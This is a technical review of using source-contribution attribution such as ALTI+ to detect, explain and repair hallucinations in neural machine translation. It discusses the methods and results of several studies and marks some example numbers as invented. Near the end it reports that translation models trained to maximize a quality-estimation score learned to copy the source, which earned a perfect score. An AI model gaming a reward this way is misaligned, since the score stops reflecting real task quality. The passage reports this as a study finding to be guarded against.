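The hallucination "The staff were very friendly and helpful." shows why it matters which part of the sentence one examines. Its source was about moving into rooms and opening windows with a view. The probabilities below are invented, and the middle column has the same value for every replacement.

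| Token | Probability with its own source | Probability with other sources | $d_t$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| "staff" | 0.20 | 0.001 | 5.30 |
| "friendly" | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.22 |
| "helpful" | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.03 |

Here the source made the network begin a hotel review, and the network generated the rest from the prefix. Most tokens would have a low source contribution even though the network did not ignore the source.

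Letting the network write a new translation for each replacement source tests the whole output instead of one step. The labelled German–English data comes close to this experiment, because the network produced the same stock sentences for many different sources. The details of those sources evidently made no difference, but their general subject might have, and only unrelated replacements could rule that out.

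### Cause or consequence

A low source contribution can also result from a hallucination. In the random-prefix experiment by Voita and colleagues, an unrelated prefix lowered the source contribution at every later step. If a network writes one wrong phrase for some other reason, the prefix for later steps no longer fits the source, and the source contribution may fall from that point on. The average over the translation would be low whether the low contribution caused the hallucination or resulted from it.

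Timing could help show whether low source contribution is a cause or a consequence of hallucination. If a model hallucinates because it relies too little on the source, source contribution should already be low at the first invented word, when the prefix is still free of hallucination. If source contribution is normal at that word and falls afterwards, the low average is mostly a consequence. The word-level labels in *HalOmi* make this comparison possible, as long as it accounts for the normal decline in source contribution over a sentence.

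To show that neglecting the source caused an error, researchers must also make the network use the source more, for example by scaling up the cross-attention output on sentences that lead to hallucinations. If the network then translates those sentences correctly, neglect was at least part of the cause. The best-known experiment of this kind reduced source use instead.

### Weakening cross-attention

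Dale and colleagues multiplied the output of every cross-attention layer in NLLB by 0.3, which should imitate detachment from the source while leaving the text fluent. They chose 0.3 because it matched the average Seq-Logprob of reference translations. They had the new translations annotated under the same protocol as the natural ones. The weakened model produced more hallucinations and more omissions.

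The ranking of detectors changed as well. The table uses the same ranking score as the earlier *HalOmi* results, averaged over the translation directions.

| Task | Detector | Natural translations | Weakened cross-attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucinations | Seq-Logprob | 0.79 | 0.72 |
| Hallucinations | ALTI+ | 0.74 | 0.83 |
| Hallucinations | LaBSE | 0.78 | 0.82 |
| Omissions | Transposed ALTI+ | 0.77 | 0.62 |
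| Omissions | XNLI | 0.65 | 0.69 |

A different mix of errors does not explain the reversal. Dale and colleagues repeated the comparison on subsets with equal numbers of each kind of error from each text source and translation direction. ALTI+ still scored lower than Seq-Logprob on natural hallucinations (0.77 versus 0.81) and higher on artificial ones (0.83 versus 0.76).

The intervention changes almost exactly what ALTI+ measures. Take the earlier example of a cross-attention block, in which the residual is (2, 0) and the two source tokens add (1, 0.5) and (0, 0.5). Multiplying the source vectors by 0.3 lowers the source contribution of that block from 0.5 to 0.23. A detector that looks for a weak source signal has an advantage on failures that somebody produced by weakening the source signal. (The calculation assumes that the contributions come from the weakened network, which Dale and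 colleagues do not specify.)

The experiment shows that weakening the source signal is enough to produce hallucinations, but it is much less informative about why they arise naturally. If most natural hallucinations had the same origin, ALTI+ should detect them about as well as the induced ones, and it doesn't. The difference of 0.06 to 0.09 is modest, but it suggests that at least some natural hallucinations have other causes.

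The extra errors may instead have come from general disruption to the model. NLLB was not trained with scaled-down cross-attention, so every later layer received unfamiliar vectors. Scaling the decoder's self-attention by the same factor would be a useful control. If that produced as many hallucinations, the loss of source information would not explain the extra errors.

### An unknown token in the prefix

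The original evidence that ALTI+ responds to hallucination also came from an induced failure. Ferrando and colleagues trained their German–English network on European Parliament proceedings and tested it on sentences from TED talks. They added the unknown-word token to the target prefix, kept the sentences whose BLEU score fell sharply as a result, and compared the source contribution with and without the token. Source contribution was clearly lower in the hallucinations, and they concluded that the network makes little use of the source when it hallucinates.

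However, every hallucinated translation had a strange token in its prefix, and none of the normal ones did. The token might have lowered the source contribution and, separately, ruined the translation. Testing this requires translations that had the added token and remained good, which the experiment already produces but discards. If their source contribution was just as low, the drop reflects the token and has little to do with hallucination. If it was normal, the evidence for a link with hallucination would be much stronger.

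Later studies relied heavily on this result. Costa-jussà and colleagues cite it when they treat a source contribution below 0.40 as a sign of hallucination, and one of their statistical tests defines hallucination by that threshold. That test can show that toxic words have low source contributions more often, but not that they are hallucinated more often.

Anyone testing a detector on induced hallucinations should therefore check which part of the network the disturbance affects and whether the detector measures the same part. An added token disturbs the prefix, a scaling factor disturbs cross-attention, and a misspelling disturbs the encoder's input. A detector can look excellent on one of these and ordinary on the others. Induced cases can show whether a measurement responds to hallucinations at all, but estimating how well it works requires natural ones.

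### Invented insults

Toxic words added in translation are a good test of whether source contribution can identify the cause of a failure, because they are serious, easy to find with word lists, and can arise in at least two ways. A model may produce an insult that has no basis in the source, or it may mistranslate a harmless word. "No Language Left Behind" uses ALTI+ to distinguish these causes in four translations into English.

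| Source language | Meaning of the source | Word examined | Source contribution | Their diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wolof | Biological clocks are self-sustaining oscillators | "idiots", in "self-absorbed idiots" | 0.35 | Hallucinated |
| Quechua | This is like symptomatic treatment | "ass", in "It's a pain in the ass." | 0.20 | Hallucinated |
| Northern Kurdish | The second claw was larger | "penis" | 0.68 | Mistranslated |
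| German | Do not joke about the Holocaust or the Nazis | "Nazis" | 0.77 | Accurate |

The numbers fit the diagnoses, and the Kurdish case is persuasive because the contributions also point to the word for "claw". But the two low values are less informative than they look. The Quechua sentence contains a form of *nanay*, which means pain, so the network probably translated that word and then completed an English idiom. After "a pain in the", it could predict the last word with little use of the source, and a correct translation containing the same idiom would probably have a low value there too. Similarly, "self-absorbed" may be a garbled version of "self-sustaining". In both cases the decisive mistake came a few words earlier, where the source contribution may well have been higher.

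The four examples also come from different languages and different kinds of word, which affect source contribution even in good translations.

The much larger study by Costa-jussà and colleagues found only a weak link between low source contribution and toxic words. Among words that translate a description of a person, the average source contribution was 0.401 for toxic words and 0.407 for the others. Of the toxic words, 45.6% had a contribution above 0.40, and Costa-jussà and colleagues suggest that many of these were mistranslations. The remaining toxic words were not necessarily hallucinations, because the share of words below 0.40 was only about nine percentage points higher among toxic words than among non-toxic words.

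They then combined source contribution with a measure of unstable wording. Their test sentences repeat each description with 30 different nouns, as in "disabled parent" and "disabled child". For each description and sentence pattern, they collected the words that the network used to translate the description and computed the Gini impurity:

$$G=1-\sum_i p_i^2$$

Here $p_i$ is the share of sentences that use word $i$. If the network always uses the same word, $G$ is 0. If it uses 30 different words, $G$ is 0.97. A value above 0.90 requires at least 11 different words, which is more than gender and number agreement would produce in most languages.

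Costa-jussà and colleagues flagged every translation with a source contribution below 0.40 and an impurity above 0.90. This rule caught 22.3% of the toxic translations while flagging 11.0% of all translations, and the figures were almost the same in 20 held-out languages (22.4% and 11.4%). It catches about twice as many toxic translations as flagging the same number at random would, and the association appears to be real. However, the rate of toxic words rises only from 0.30% overall to 0.60% among flagged translations, so about 994 of every 1,000 flagged translations have no toxic word in that position. They present the rule as a way to explain toxicity, not as a detector.

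Low source contribution is also a limited explanation. Unstable wording suggests that the network has not learned a reliable translation for the description. That could cause both a low source contribution and a bad choice of word, without either causing the other. In their appendix, Costa-jussà and colleagues claim only that the level of source contribution "may play some small role" in creating toxic translations.

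### Four combinations of contribution and correctness

Output can be correct or incorrect whether source contribution is high or low. The first value below is an average over a whole English–Spanish translation from *HalOmi*, and the other two are for single words. Ferrando and colleagues show the second example in a heatmap.

| Source contribution | Translation | Example | Value | Possible reason |
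|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Wrong | A date and time became a sentence about a social-security bill | 0.23 | The source gave the network little to translate, so it continued its own text |
| Low | Correct | "into" after "introducing" | No figure given | The prefix already made the word likely |
| High | Wrong | The Kurdish word for "claw" became "penis" | 0.68 | The network used the right word and mistranslated it |
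| High | Correct | "Nazis" from German | 0.77 | The network translated the source word |

Mistranslated rare words often belong in the third row. NLLB translated "big guys" as "cygranos", which is not a Spanish word, in a sentence with an average source contribution of 0.60. A good translation in the same direction, about the comedian Larry Grayson, had an average of 0.64. The German clause about goods sent for exhibition, which the detector in *Understanding and Detecting Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation via Model Introspection* missed, may be another example, but the paper doesn't report its total source contribution. Copying the source can also produce a high contribution, and copying is sometimes correct, as when NLLB copied the name "Kemet." with a contribution of 0.69.

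Two very short NLLB translations from the same data both had a source contribution of 0.58. The model translated "Jeez." as "Dios mío.", which is fine, and "Bye," as "Hasta luego, amigo.", which adds a word for "friend" that is not in the source. No threshold on source contribution could separate the two, but comparing the meaning of each translation with its source does. A sensible diagnosis therefore first establishes whether the translation is wrong, and only then uses source contribution to decide where to look for the cause.

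### Noisy and memorized training pairs

A wrong translation with a low source contribution can have several causes. One is training data in which the paired sentences do not match. A network trained on many such pairs can learn to produce a particular sentence largely regardless of the source.

Guerreiro and colleagues found direct signs of this in the multilingual M2M networks. More than one in eight hallucinations in Tamil contained toxic words. The same outputs recurred for different sources and in networks of different sizes, and some exactly matched reference translations in the web-crawled training text. SMaLL100, a smaller network that learned from the largest M2M network, reproduced its teacher's toxic hallucinations. A low source contribution would accurately describe what these networks did, but the explanation lies in the training data.

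Costa-jussà and colleagues tested that explanation by training separate networks to translate English into eight languages or scripts, on data with and without sentence pairs in which one side contained more toxic words than the other. Removing these pairs cut the number of toxic words detected in the translations by 89%, from 17,080 to 1,853. Translation quality hardly changed except in French, where the unfiltered network was much worse. Excluding French, the reduction was 91%.

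This is far stronger evidence about cause than a difference of 0.006 in average source contribution. However, the same word lists were used to select the training pairs and to count toxic words afterwards, so both steps would miss insults that aren't on the lists. Costa-jussà and colleagues also do not report source contribution for the filtered networks, so it is unclear whether filtering made them use the source more or only made toxic words unlikely outputs.

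Memorization is a related cause. According to Xu and colleagues' summary of earlier work, Raunak and colleagues traced hallucinations under disturbed input to rare training examples that networks tend to memorize, and natural hallucinations to noise in the training corpus. Either could produce the same low source contribution, but the remedies differ. A memorized pair may be a good translation that the model reproduces for the wrong source sentence, and a filter for mismatched pairs would not remove it.

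### Unfamiliar text

A network may also make little use of the source because the encoder has not extracted anything useful from it. In *Probing Causes of Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translations*, Yan, Meng and Zhou (2022) looked for where the information is lost. They applied an English–German network trained on news to TED talks. They counted a translation as hallucinated if it shared almost no words or word pairs with the reference translation, which gave 652 cases among 7,883 sentences. They then froze the network and trained a small extra layer to predict the words of the reference from the vectors at each encoder layer.

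| Vectors used for prediction | Accuracy, all sentences | Accuracy, hallucinated sentences | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word embeddings, before the first layer | 39.0% | 28.6% | 10.4 points |
| After the sixth encoder layer | 43.4% | 31.5% | 11.9 points |

Most of the gap exists before the encoder processes the sentence, which suggests that these sentences contain words the network never learned to translate well. If so, reliance on the prefix is a symptom of that problem, and forcing the decoder to use the source more would make its output depend more on words it cannot translate well.

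The selection method weakens this conclusion. Yan and colleagues chose sentences whose translations had almost nothing in common with the reference, then measured how well the model predicted that same reference. If the reference were a very free human translation, both results would occur without any hallucination. The method also makes comparisons between kinds of text unreliable. It labeled 121 of 2,000 legal sentences and 868 of 2,000 computing sentences as hallucinations, but an acceptable translation of a short computing text can easily share no words with the reference.

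Yan and colleagues also removed cross-attention from one decoder layer at a time. Removing it from the last layer reduced word accuracy from 68.0% to 5.4% for all sentences and from 55.3% to 4.6% for the hallucinated ones. The gap between the two groups shrank from 12.7 percentage points to 0.8, and they conclude from this that cross-attention is the part of the decoder most affected by hallucination.

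The gap could hardly have stayed as large, however, because accuracy collapsed for every sentence. Accuracy on hallucinated sentences was 81% of the overall accuracy before the removal and 85% after it, a small change. The experiment confirms that the last layer needs cross-attention to choose words. It does not show whether cross-attention failed or only passed on poor information from the encoder, and a single source contribution can't distinguish between those possibilities either.

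Unfamiliar text is less likely to cause hallucinations in networks with broad training data. Guerreiro and colleagues compared medical text with Wikipedia text in 18 translation directions. For low-resource languages, the smallest M2M network hallucinated in 6.3% of the medical translations and 7.8% of the Wikipedia translations, and the larger networks did not hallucinate more on medical text either. The researchers suggest that the 7.5 billion training sentences from the web already cover many subjects. But very short or broken inputs still cause errors. Dale and colleagues found many of the severe errors in *HalOmi* in dates, fragments and sentences with typos, which are uncommon in NLLB's training data. NLLB's developers had removed artificial training pairs with sentences of fewer than 15 characters.

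### Scarce training data

The amount of training data for a language is among the strongest predictors of hallucination. Guerreiro and colleagues measured hallucination rates in 64 translation directions between English and 32 other languages. The table gives average rates, with medians in brackets for the low-resource group.

| Network | Low-resource | Mid-resource | High-resource |
|---|---|---|---|
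| M2M, 418 million parameters | 15.2% (2.9%) | 0.25% | 0.025% |
| M2M, 1.2 billion | 12.5% (1.4%) | 0.11% | 0.010% |
| M2M, 12 billion | 11.2% (2.2%) | 0.03% | 0% |
| SMaLL100, 330 million | 2.4% (0.6%) | 0.06% | 0.005% |

The averages are far above the medians, so a few languages account for many of the hallucinations. Hallucinations were also more common in translation out of English than into it, at 6.2% versus 1.8% for the smallest M2M network. The human labels in *HalOmi* show the same difference for low-resource languages, but high-resource languages had more hallucinations in translation into English.

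Some of these hallucinations may be artefacts of the measurement. Guerreiro and colleagues used ALTI+ to find detached translations, with thresholds that flagged the lowest 0.02% of scores on high-resource news text. Normal source contribution can be much lower for translation into a language such as Zulu. They discarded flagged translations only if their LaBSE or CometKiwi scores matched the best tenth of the news translations, so a mediocre but genuine translation could still count as a hallucination. The true rates are probably high, given how large the differences are, but the exact figures depend on treating low source contribution as abnormal in languages where it may be normal.

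The comparison with SMaLL100 is the closest thing to a test of whether greater use of the source would help. SMaLL100 has only three decoder layers, whereas the M2M networks in the comparison have 12, and it was trained on equal amounts of text for every translation direction. Guerreiro and colleagues found that it had consistently higher source contributions and far fewer hallucinations in low-resource languages. Other things being equal, a shallower decoder should lower the ALTI+ total, so the higher values are more striking. However, SMaLL100 reads the target-language tag in the encoder, so the tag's contribution counts towards the source.

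These results fit the idea that neglect of the source causes hallucinations, but the architecture and the training data changed together, and either change alone could have reduced hallucinations. A network can also keep using a source that it has not learned to translate, and Guerreiro and colleagues caution that SMaLL100's translations are not necessarily better. Across low-resource languages, its hallucination rates correlated only weakly with translation quality, while the M2M networks' rates correlated strongly.

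Finding the cause of a particular failure therefore takes a separate test for each candidate:

| Suspected cause | Intervention | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Early mistake in the prefix | Supply the first few words of a correct translation | The rest of the translation improves |
| Too little use of the source | Scale up cross-attention for this sentence | The invented content disappears |
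| Unfamiliar wording | Rewrite the source with common words and the same meaning | The network translates the new version correctly |
| Mismatched or memorized training pair | Search the training data for the output, remove the matching pairs and retrain | The output no longer appears |
| Scarce data | Add parallel text for this language and retrain | Hallucinations become rarer across the language |

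The first three need only a few extra translations, so they are worth trying before anyone retrains a network.

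## Replacing a flagged translation

A system can often repair a hallucination without knowing its cause, by translating the sentence again and keeping a better result. Guerreiro and colleagues tried this on their German–English data with a procedure they call DeHallucinator:

1. Flag a translation if its detector score is suspicious.
2. Generate several new translations of the same source.
3. Score the new translations and keep the best one.

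In one experiment, researchers took 200 translations that Seq-Logprob had flagged, generated ten alternatives for each, and used COMET-QE to choose among them. The share of correct translations rose from 33% to 85%, and the hallucination rate fell by about two thirds. COMET-QE was one of the worst detectors in their data, yet it worked better than Seq-Logprob for choosing replacements. How well a score detects hallucinations is therefore a poor guide to how useful it is for choosing among alternatives.

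A slightly altered network usually translates the same sentence correctly, so Guerreiro and colleagues conclude that most hallucinations result from "bad luck" during generation. Fully detached hallucinations were the hardest to repair. Only 4 of the 44 distinct outputs of this type were exact copies of training translations, but the others contained long strings that are frequent in the training data.

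### Generating the alternatives

The altered networks come from Monte Carlo dropout. Dropout sets random components of a network's vectors to zero during training, so the network does not come to depend on any one of them. Translation systems normally switch it off after training, but Monte Carlo dropout leaves it on, so each run uses a slightly different network and can produce a different translation.

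Dale and colleagues compared this method with other ways of generating alternatives on 600 sentences, 150 each from fully detached hallucinations, strongly detached hallucinations, other errors and correct translations. The other methods included a wider beam search, random sampling, and diverse beam search, which pushes the candidates to differ from one another. Ten beam searches with dropout clearly gave the best final translations. Quality was still rising at ten candidates, so generating more would help if there is compute to spare.

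Their explanation is that dropout produces variation where the network is uncertain. The alternatives have plausible weaknesses. Candidates from one beam search often differ by only a word or two, so all ten may be versions of the same hallucinated hotel review. Sampling gives more variety by picking less probable tokens, but a bad pick stays in the prefix. With dropout, each run still searches for a probable translation, but it may start with a different word.

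The advantage may not extend to every model. *Mitigating Hallucinated Translations in Large Language Models with Hallucination-focused Preference Optimization* also tested dropout, on the language model ALMA-7B-R, but got its best results by sampling only tokens with a probability of at least 0.02.

### Choosing by source contribution

Dale and colleagues then compared scores for choosing among the ten candidates. The table gives the average COMET score (higher is better) of the final translations, grouped by the quality of the original translation.

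| Chosen by | Fully detached | Strongly detached | Other errors | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No replacement | −1.23 | −0.97 | −0.59 | 0.27 |
| ALTI+ | −0.17 | −0.24 | −0.39 | 0.25 |
| COMET-QE | −0.21 | −0.13 | −0.14 | 0.35 |
| LaBSE | −0.07 | −0.12 | −0.26 | 0.39 |

Judged by COMET, ALTI+ does slightly better than COMET-QE on fully detached hallucinations and worse on everything else. But COMET scores may be biased towards COMET-QE, because the two metrics are closely related. When Dale and colleagues judged the same translations by XNLI, ALTI+ averaged 80 and COMET-QE 77. ALTI+ slightly lowered the quality of translations that were already correct, according to both COMET and XNLI.

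Three annotators also judged translations of 200 sentences, which Dale and colleagues chose to resemble the mix that a good detector flags.

| Chosen by | Correct | Other errors | Hallucinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| No replacement | 20% | 27% | 53% |
| ALTI+ | 49% | 29% | 22% |
| COMET-QE | 54% | 24% | 22% |
| LaBSE | 56% | 28% | 16% |

All three scores cut hallucinations by a factor of roughly 2.5 to 3. ALTI+ and COMET-QE do not differ significantly in correct translations (p = 0.12), but LaBSE is significantly better than ALTI+ on both hallucinations and correct translations. ALTI+ is therefore a reasonable choice for languages that the external models handle badly, but second best for other languages.

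No detector picked these 200 sentences, so the evaluation doesn't show how well ALTI+ works when it both flags translations and chooses their replacements. Using one score for both steps is a weakness because ALTI+ would miss a hallucination with a normal source contribution when flagging, and could choose a similar one as the replacement.

### Why good translations are harder to rank

With the invented averages used earlier, 0.60 for sound translations and 0.40 for fully detached ones, a detached candidate would almost never score higher than a sound one. But a candidate that says "police stabbed him" instead of "police closed in on him" may use the German verb just as much as a correct translation does, so their scores would follow the same distribution. If three of ten candidates contain such an error, the highest-scoring one would be wrong 30% of the time, the same as one picked at random.

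Source contribution varies with a word's position and type, so even among sound candidates, choosing the highest average may favour one that stops early or leaves out small words.

The loss on correct translations is small enough to tolerate. By the earlier estimate, ALTI+ catches 900 fully detached translations and raises 15,600 false alarms per million. Replacing the 900 would gain 1.06 COMET points each, or 954 in total. If every false alarm were a correct translation, replacing them would lose 0.02 points each, or 312 in total. The repair would also require 165,000 extra beam searches. Keeping the original unless a candidate beats it by a clear margin should avoid many needless replacements.

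### Source-contrastive decoding

Another approach is to reward dependence on the source while the network is still writing. In *Mitigating Hallucinations and Off-target Machine Translation with Source-Contrastive and Language-Contrastive Decoding*, Sennrich, Vamvas and Mohammadshahi (2023) look for a translation that is probable with the right source $x$ but improbable with a random other source $x'$. Beam search minimizes

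$$s(y,x)=\sum_{t=1}^{T}-\log\Big(P(y_t\mid y_{<t},x)-\lambda\,P(y_t\mid y_{<t},x')\Big)$$

where $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. They used 0.7, which they tuned on one translation direction. The logarithm requires a positive difference, so an implementation has to exclude tokens that are much more probable with the wrong source.

In the earlier invented example, "helpful" had a probability of 0.80 with its own source and 0.78 with other sources. Its adjusted value is 0.80 − 0.7 × 0.78, or 0.25. The value for "staff" barely changes, from 0.20 to 0.199. The method therefore does little to stop the network from starting a hotel review, but the penalties on the later words lower the review's overall score, so another candidate may score higher.

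Sennrich and colleagues tested the method on two multilingual networks and 57 translation directions, most of which had little training data. They counted a translation as a probable hallucination if its chrF score, which measures overlap with a reference translation in short character sequences, was below 10 out of 100.

| | M2M, 418 million parameters | SMaLL100 |
|---|---|---|
| chrF below 10, ordinary decoding | 7.3% | 5.6% |
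| chrF below 10, source-contrastive | 2.4% | 2.5% |
| Oscillatory, ordinary decoding | 9.3% | 5.9% |
| Oscillatory, source-contrastive | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| BLEU in four high-resource directions, ordinary decoding | 37.2 | 38.7 |
| BLEU in four high-resource directions, source-contrastive | 36.4 | 37.9 |

The reductions are large, and the method needs no detector, external model or retraining. One random source is enough, since using three raised average chrF by only another 0.1. However, nobody read the translations, and a low chrF score can also mean output in the wrong language.

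The method requires a second prediction at every step, and it lowered BLEU by 0.8 in the high-resource directions, where there were practically no hallucinations to remove. Part of this loss may occur because the formula also penalizes correct words that follow from the prefix. Applying the method only to flagged translations would avoid most of the extra computation and most of the loss in BLEU.

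As another side effect, M2M produced English instead of the target language more often, in 375 of 57,684 outputs, up from 260. A faithful English translation is probable only with the right source, so a penalty on source-independent text does not suppress it. Sennrich and colleagues added a second penalty, on tokens that are also probable when the network receives the tag for English or for the source language. This cut the number of English outputs to 88 and the share of translations with chrF below 10 to 1.2%.

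### Using contributions to steer attention

Contribution scores can also guide the repair. In *Paying More Attention to Source Context*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2024) use the length of the transformed vectors to find the source token that contributes most to the next word. They multiply the attention scores of that token and its neighbours by a factor greater than 1. This raises positive scores but makes negative ones more negative, so it doesn't always increase attention.

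With the language model Llama 2 7B, the method raised COMET scores (here on a scale of 0 to 100) by an average of 4.7 points across four translation directions. Most of that gain came from English–Chinese, where the score rose from 42.8 to 57.0. In a human evaluation of 100 sentences, 64 of which originally had hallucinated translations, the method cut hallucinations by a factor of at least 2.5. Zhang and colleagues collected their test sentences using a contribution-based measure, which probably favours a method meant to correct low source contribution. On ordinary test sentences, translation quality hardly changed.

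Nourbakhsh and colleagues inserted attribution scores into the cross-attention of a second translation network to direct its attention towards the tokens that the attribution method favoured. This rarely improved the network's translations and often made them worse. Replacing the attention weights outright was particularly damaging.

### Training against hallucinated translations

Much of the recent work aims to prevent hallucinations through training, so that a system does not have to check and repair every output. *Mitigating Hallucinated Translations in Large Language Models with Hallucination-focused Preference Optimization* turns the repair procedure into a source of training data. The researchers had ALMA-7B-R translate between 2 and 10 million English sentences into each of five languages. They flagged hallucinations with BLASER-QE, generated 40 alternatives for each, and chose the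 best with LaBSE. This gave about 16,600 pairs of a preferred translation $y_p$ and a hallucinated one $y_d$. Apart from an added weighting term, the training loss is

$$-\log\sigma\Big(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_p\mid x)}{\pi(y_d\mid x)}\Big)-\log\pi(y_p\mid x)$$

where $\pi$ is the model's probability, $\sigma$ is the logistic function and $\beta$ is a constant. The first term widens the gap between the two translations, and the second makes the preferred one more probable.

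Training with both terms lowered the average hallucination rate from 0.127% to 0.005%. The first term alone raised it to 3.6%, almost entirely because of Russian. A likely reason is that the model can widen the gap while making both translations less probable. The second term alone lowered the rate only to 0.078%.

Repairing flagged outputs at translation time still did slightly better, at 0.002%, but it requires a detector to check every translation. The training also seems to work best on blatant failures. With the detection threshold lowered to include milder cases, the reduction fell from 96% to 75%.

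In *M²PO*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2025) show that quality-estimation models often give high scores to fluent translations with partial hallucinations or omissions. To correct for this, they multiply each quality score by a coefficient between 0.1 and 1, which a language model assigns according to how well the meanings match. A fluent translation with a quality score of 90 and a coefficient of 0.3 drops to 27, below a plainer but faithful one with a score of 80. As training goes on, the reward gives more weight to the model's own log-probability. For a model with 9 billion parameters, this training raised the share of source content that survived translation from 96.1% to 97.9%, compared with 97.1% for ordinary preference training.

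None of these training methods uses contribution scores. *Word Alignment as Preference for Machine Translation* (2024) chooses its preference pairs with an automatic word aligner. *Multi-Hypothesis Distillation of Multilingual Neural Translation Models for Low-Resource Languages* (2025) has a larger network translate each source several ways and trains small networks on the results. This reduced hallucinations in most language pairs.

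*Finding the Translation Switch* does intervene inside the model, but it does so by amplifying a feature associated with starting to translate. This lowered the English–Chinese rate of hallucinations, broadly defined, from 19.2% to 10.4%. The closest recent use of contributions is outside translation. *Mitigating Multimodal LLMs Hallucinations via Relevance Propagation at Inference Time* (2026) applies the AttnLRP rules to models that process more than text.

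### When the highest score belongs to a bad translation

Contribution scores would be a risky training target, and they carry a milder form of the same risk when used to choose among candidates. A detector only has to recognize translations with unusually low scores. A selection step looks for the highest score, and some bad translations score very well. Four candidates for "Schaue um dich herum.", with invented values, illustrate this:

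| Candidate | Source contribution | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| "Look around you." | 0.60 | None |
| "Show yourself around." | 0.62 | Mistranslation |
| "Look." | 0.66 | Omission |
| "Schaue um dich herum." | 0.71 | Copy of the source |

Choosing the candidate with the highest value would return the German sentence. Generating more candidates makes a copy more likely. If each has a 2% chance of being a copy, the chance of at least one copy is 18% with 10 candidates and 55% with 40.

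External scores have the same weakness. In *Mending the Holes*, Liu, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) trained language models to maximize a quality-estimation score, and in some translation directions the models learned to copy the source, which received a perfect quality score. The researchers added a word-alignment score to discourage omissions and invented content, but copied words also score highly on it. To prevent copying, they identified the language of each output and gave the lowest possible reward to any output in the wrong language.

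The same check should come before any selection by source contribution, along with a comparison of lengths to catch translations that stop early. Names and other text that should stay unchanged need an exception. Neither check would catch a mistranslation such as translating the Kurdish word for "claw" as "penis". It is safer to use ALTI+ to discard candidates with unusually low values, then choose among the rest with a score that compares meanings, such as LaBSE.

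## Measuring source contribution in large language models that translate

Most of the measurements described so far rely on the encoded source entering the decoder separately, through cross-attention. Large language models usually have only a decoder, whose self-attention layers process the instruction, any example translations, the source and the translation so far as one sequence. The architecture does not mark where the source begins or ends, so the analyst has to divide the sequence into parts and add up the contributions within each.

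### Dividing the prompt into parts

The original ALTI suits a single sequence, in which each token can draw only on itself and earlier tokens. If $c_{t,i}$ is again the contribution of token $i$ to the prediction at step $t$, the contribution of a part $P$ to a translation of $T$ tokens is

$$R(P)=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\sum_{i\in P}c_{t,i}$$

The contributions of all parts sum to 1, so the source's share depends on what else the prompt contains. Two invented translations show the difficulty:

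| | Instruction | Examples | Source | Prefix | Source ÷ (source + prefix) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal translation | 0.04 | 0.46 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| Copy of an example | 0.04 | 0.76 | 0.12 | 0.08 | 0.60 |

A source contribution of 0.30 would look alarming in the English–German network, where the average is 0.65, but it could be normal for a prompt with several examples. Rescaling the source and prefix contributions to sum to 1, as in the last column, completely hides the copying, although it seems to make the two settings comparable. It is safer to report every part and to build the baseline with exactly the same prompt.

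The analyst also has to decide how to count labels in the prompt. If the prompt ends with "English:", the model predicts the first word of the translation at that label's position, so the label may receive a large share of the contribution through the residual connection.

### Llama 2 and Tower with five examples

In *Analyzing Context Contributions in LLM-based Machine Translation*, Zaranis, Guerreiro and Martins (2024) applied ALTI to Llama 2 7B and to Tower 7B, which is Llama 2 7B trained on a further 20 billion tokens, a third of them from parallel text. They also tested Tower-Mono, which had the same amount of further training but no parallel text, and TowerInstruct, which is Tower fine-tuned on translation instructions. Each prompt had five example translations, chosen for their similarity to the source and placed in random order. The models translated between English and German and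 between English and Russian, with just over 1,000 sentences in each direction.

Earlier examples contributed more than later ones. In the two models without parallel training data, the first example contributed the most in over 95% of prompts, compared with 20% expected by chance. The source side of an example also contributed more than its target side. Tower relied on the examples much less than Llama 2, while Tower-Mono behaved much like Llama 2. Tower's parallel training data therefore seems to cause the difference.

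Part of the advantage of early examples may come from how contributions combine across layers. If a sequence has three tokens and each position draws equally on itself and the positions before it, each token contributes a third to the last position after one layer. After two layers, the first, second and third tokens contribute 61%, 28% and 11%, because the second position already contains information from the first token. Real models keep more of each vector in its own position, but the effect can build up over the 32 layers of Llama 2 7B. The same effect would favour the source side of an example, which comes before the target side.

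Zaranis and colleagues checked whether position alone explained the bias towards early examples by putting an instruction at the start of the prompt. This contributed very little, but the evidence is weaker than it seems, because the instruction was one short sentence and the method adds up contributions over tokens. In a more convincing test, they replaced the last example with the test sentence and its translation. The bias shrank considerably, especially in Tower, so content matters as well as position. The finding about parallel text is more secure than either positional result, because the models compared have the same architecture and were given the same prompts.

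The number of tokens could explain another pattern. From German to English, the source side of every example contributed more than the target side of any example. From English to German, the two sides alternated in rank, with the first example's source above its target, and that target above the second example's source. Llama 2's tokenizer generally splits German into more tokens than English, which would raise the German side's total contribution in both directions. Dividing each part's contribution by its number of tokens would test this explanation.

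### Source use during generation

Zaranis and colleagues also divided each translation into ten equal segments. In Tower, the source had the highest average contribution in every segment. The prefix contributed more as it grew, and the source contributed less near the end, much as Voita and colleagues found with LRP in encoder-decoder networks. The prefix's contribution rose more steeply when translating from English to German than in the opposite direction.

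One hallucination looked very different, with Tower copying the English translation from the first example instead of translating the German source sentence. The source contributed only about a quarter as much as the source side of that example. As the output went on, the first example's contribution rose steeply and the source's fell. Llama 2 translated the same sentence correctly, with a normal pattern of contributions.

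A low source contribution at the start of a translation does not reliably signal an error. In another case, both models first relied mostly on the first example. Llama 2 then used the source more and translated correctly, while Tower used it less and less and copied the example. Zaranis and colleagues also show correct translations that began with low source contributions because the examples resembled the source.

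The evidence on hallucination is mostly such inspected cases, plus one small detection test. Zaranis and colleagues used a larger language model, Llama 3 70B, to label full hallucinations. They then measured how well low source contribution identified these hallucinations in the three settings that had at least ten.

| Model and direction | Hallucinations | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Tower, German–English | 11 | 0.973 |
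| Tower, English–Russian | 10 | 0.887 |
| Llama 2, English–Russian | 23 | 0.523 |

The cases are few and no person labelled them, so this is far from a detection benchmark. But the standard errors for the two English–Russian results are only about 0.06 to 0.07, so chance is unlikely to explain the gap between them. Zaranis and colleagues found that Tower's hallucinations were usually exact copies of example translations in the prompt, whereas Llama 2's were not. Low source contribution may therefore reveal that a model used other text in the prompt but miss other kinds of hallucination. Comparing the output with the example translations would find exact copies without any attribution method.

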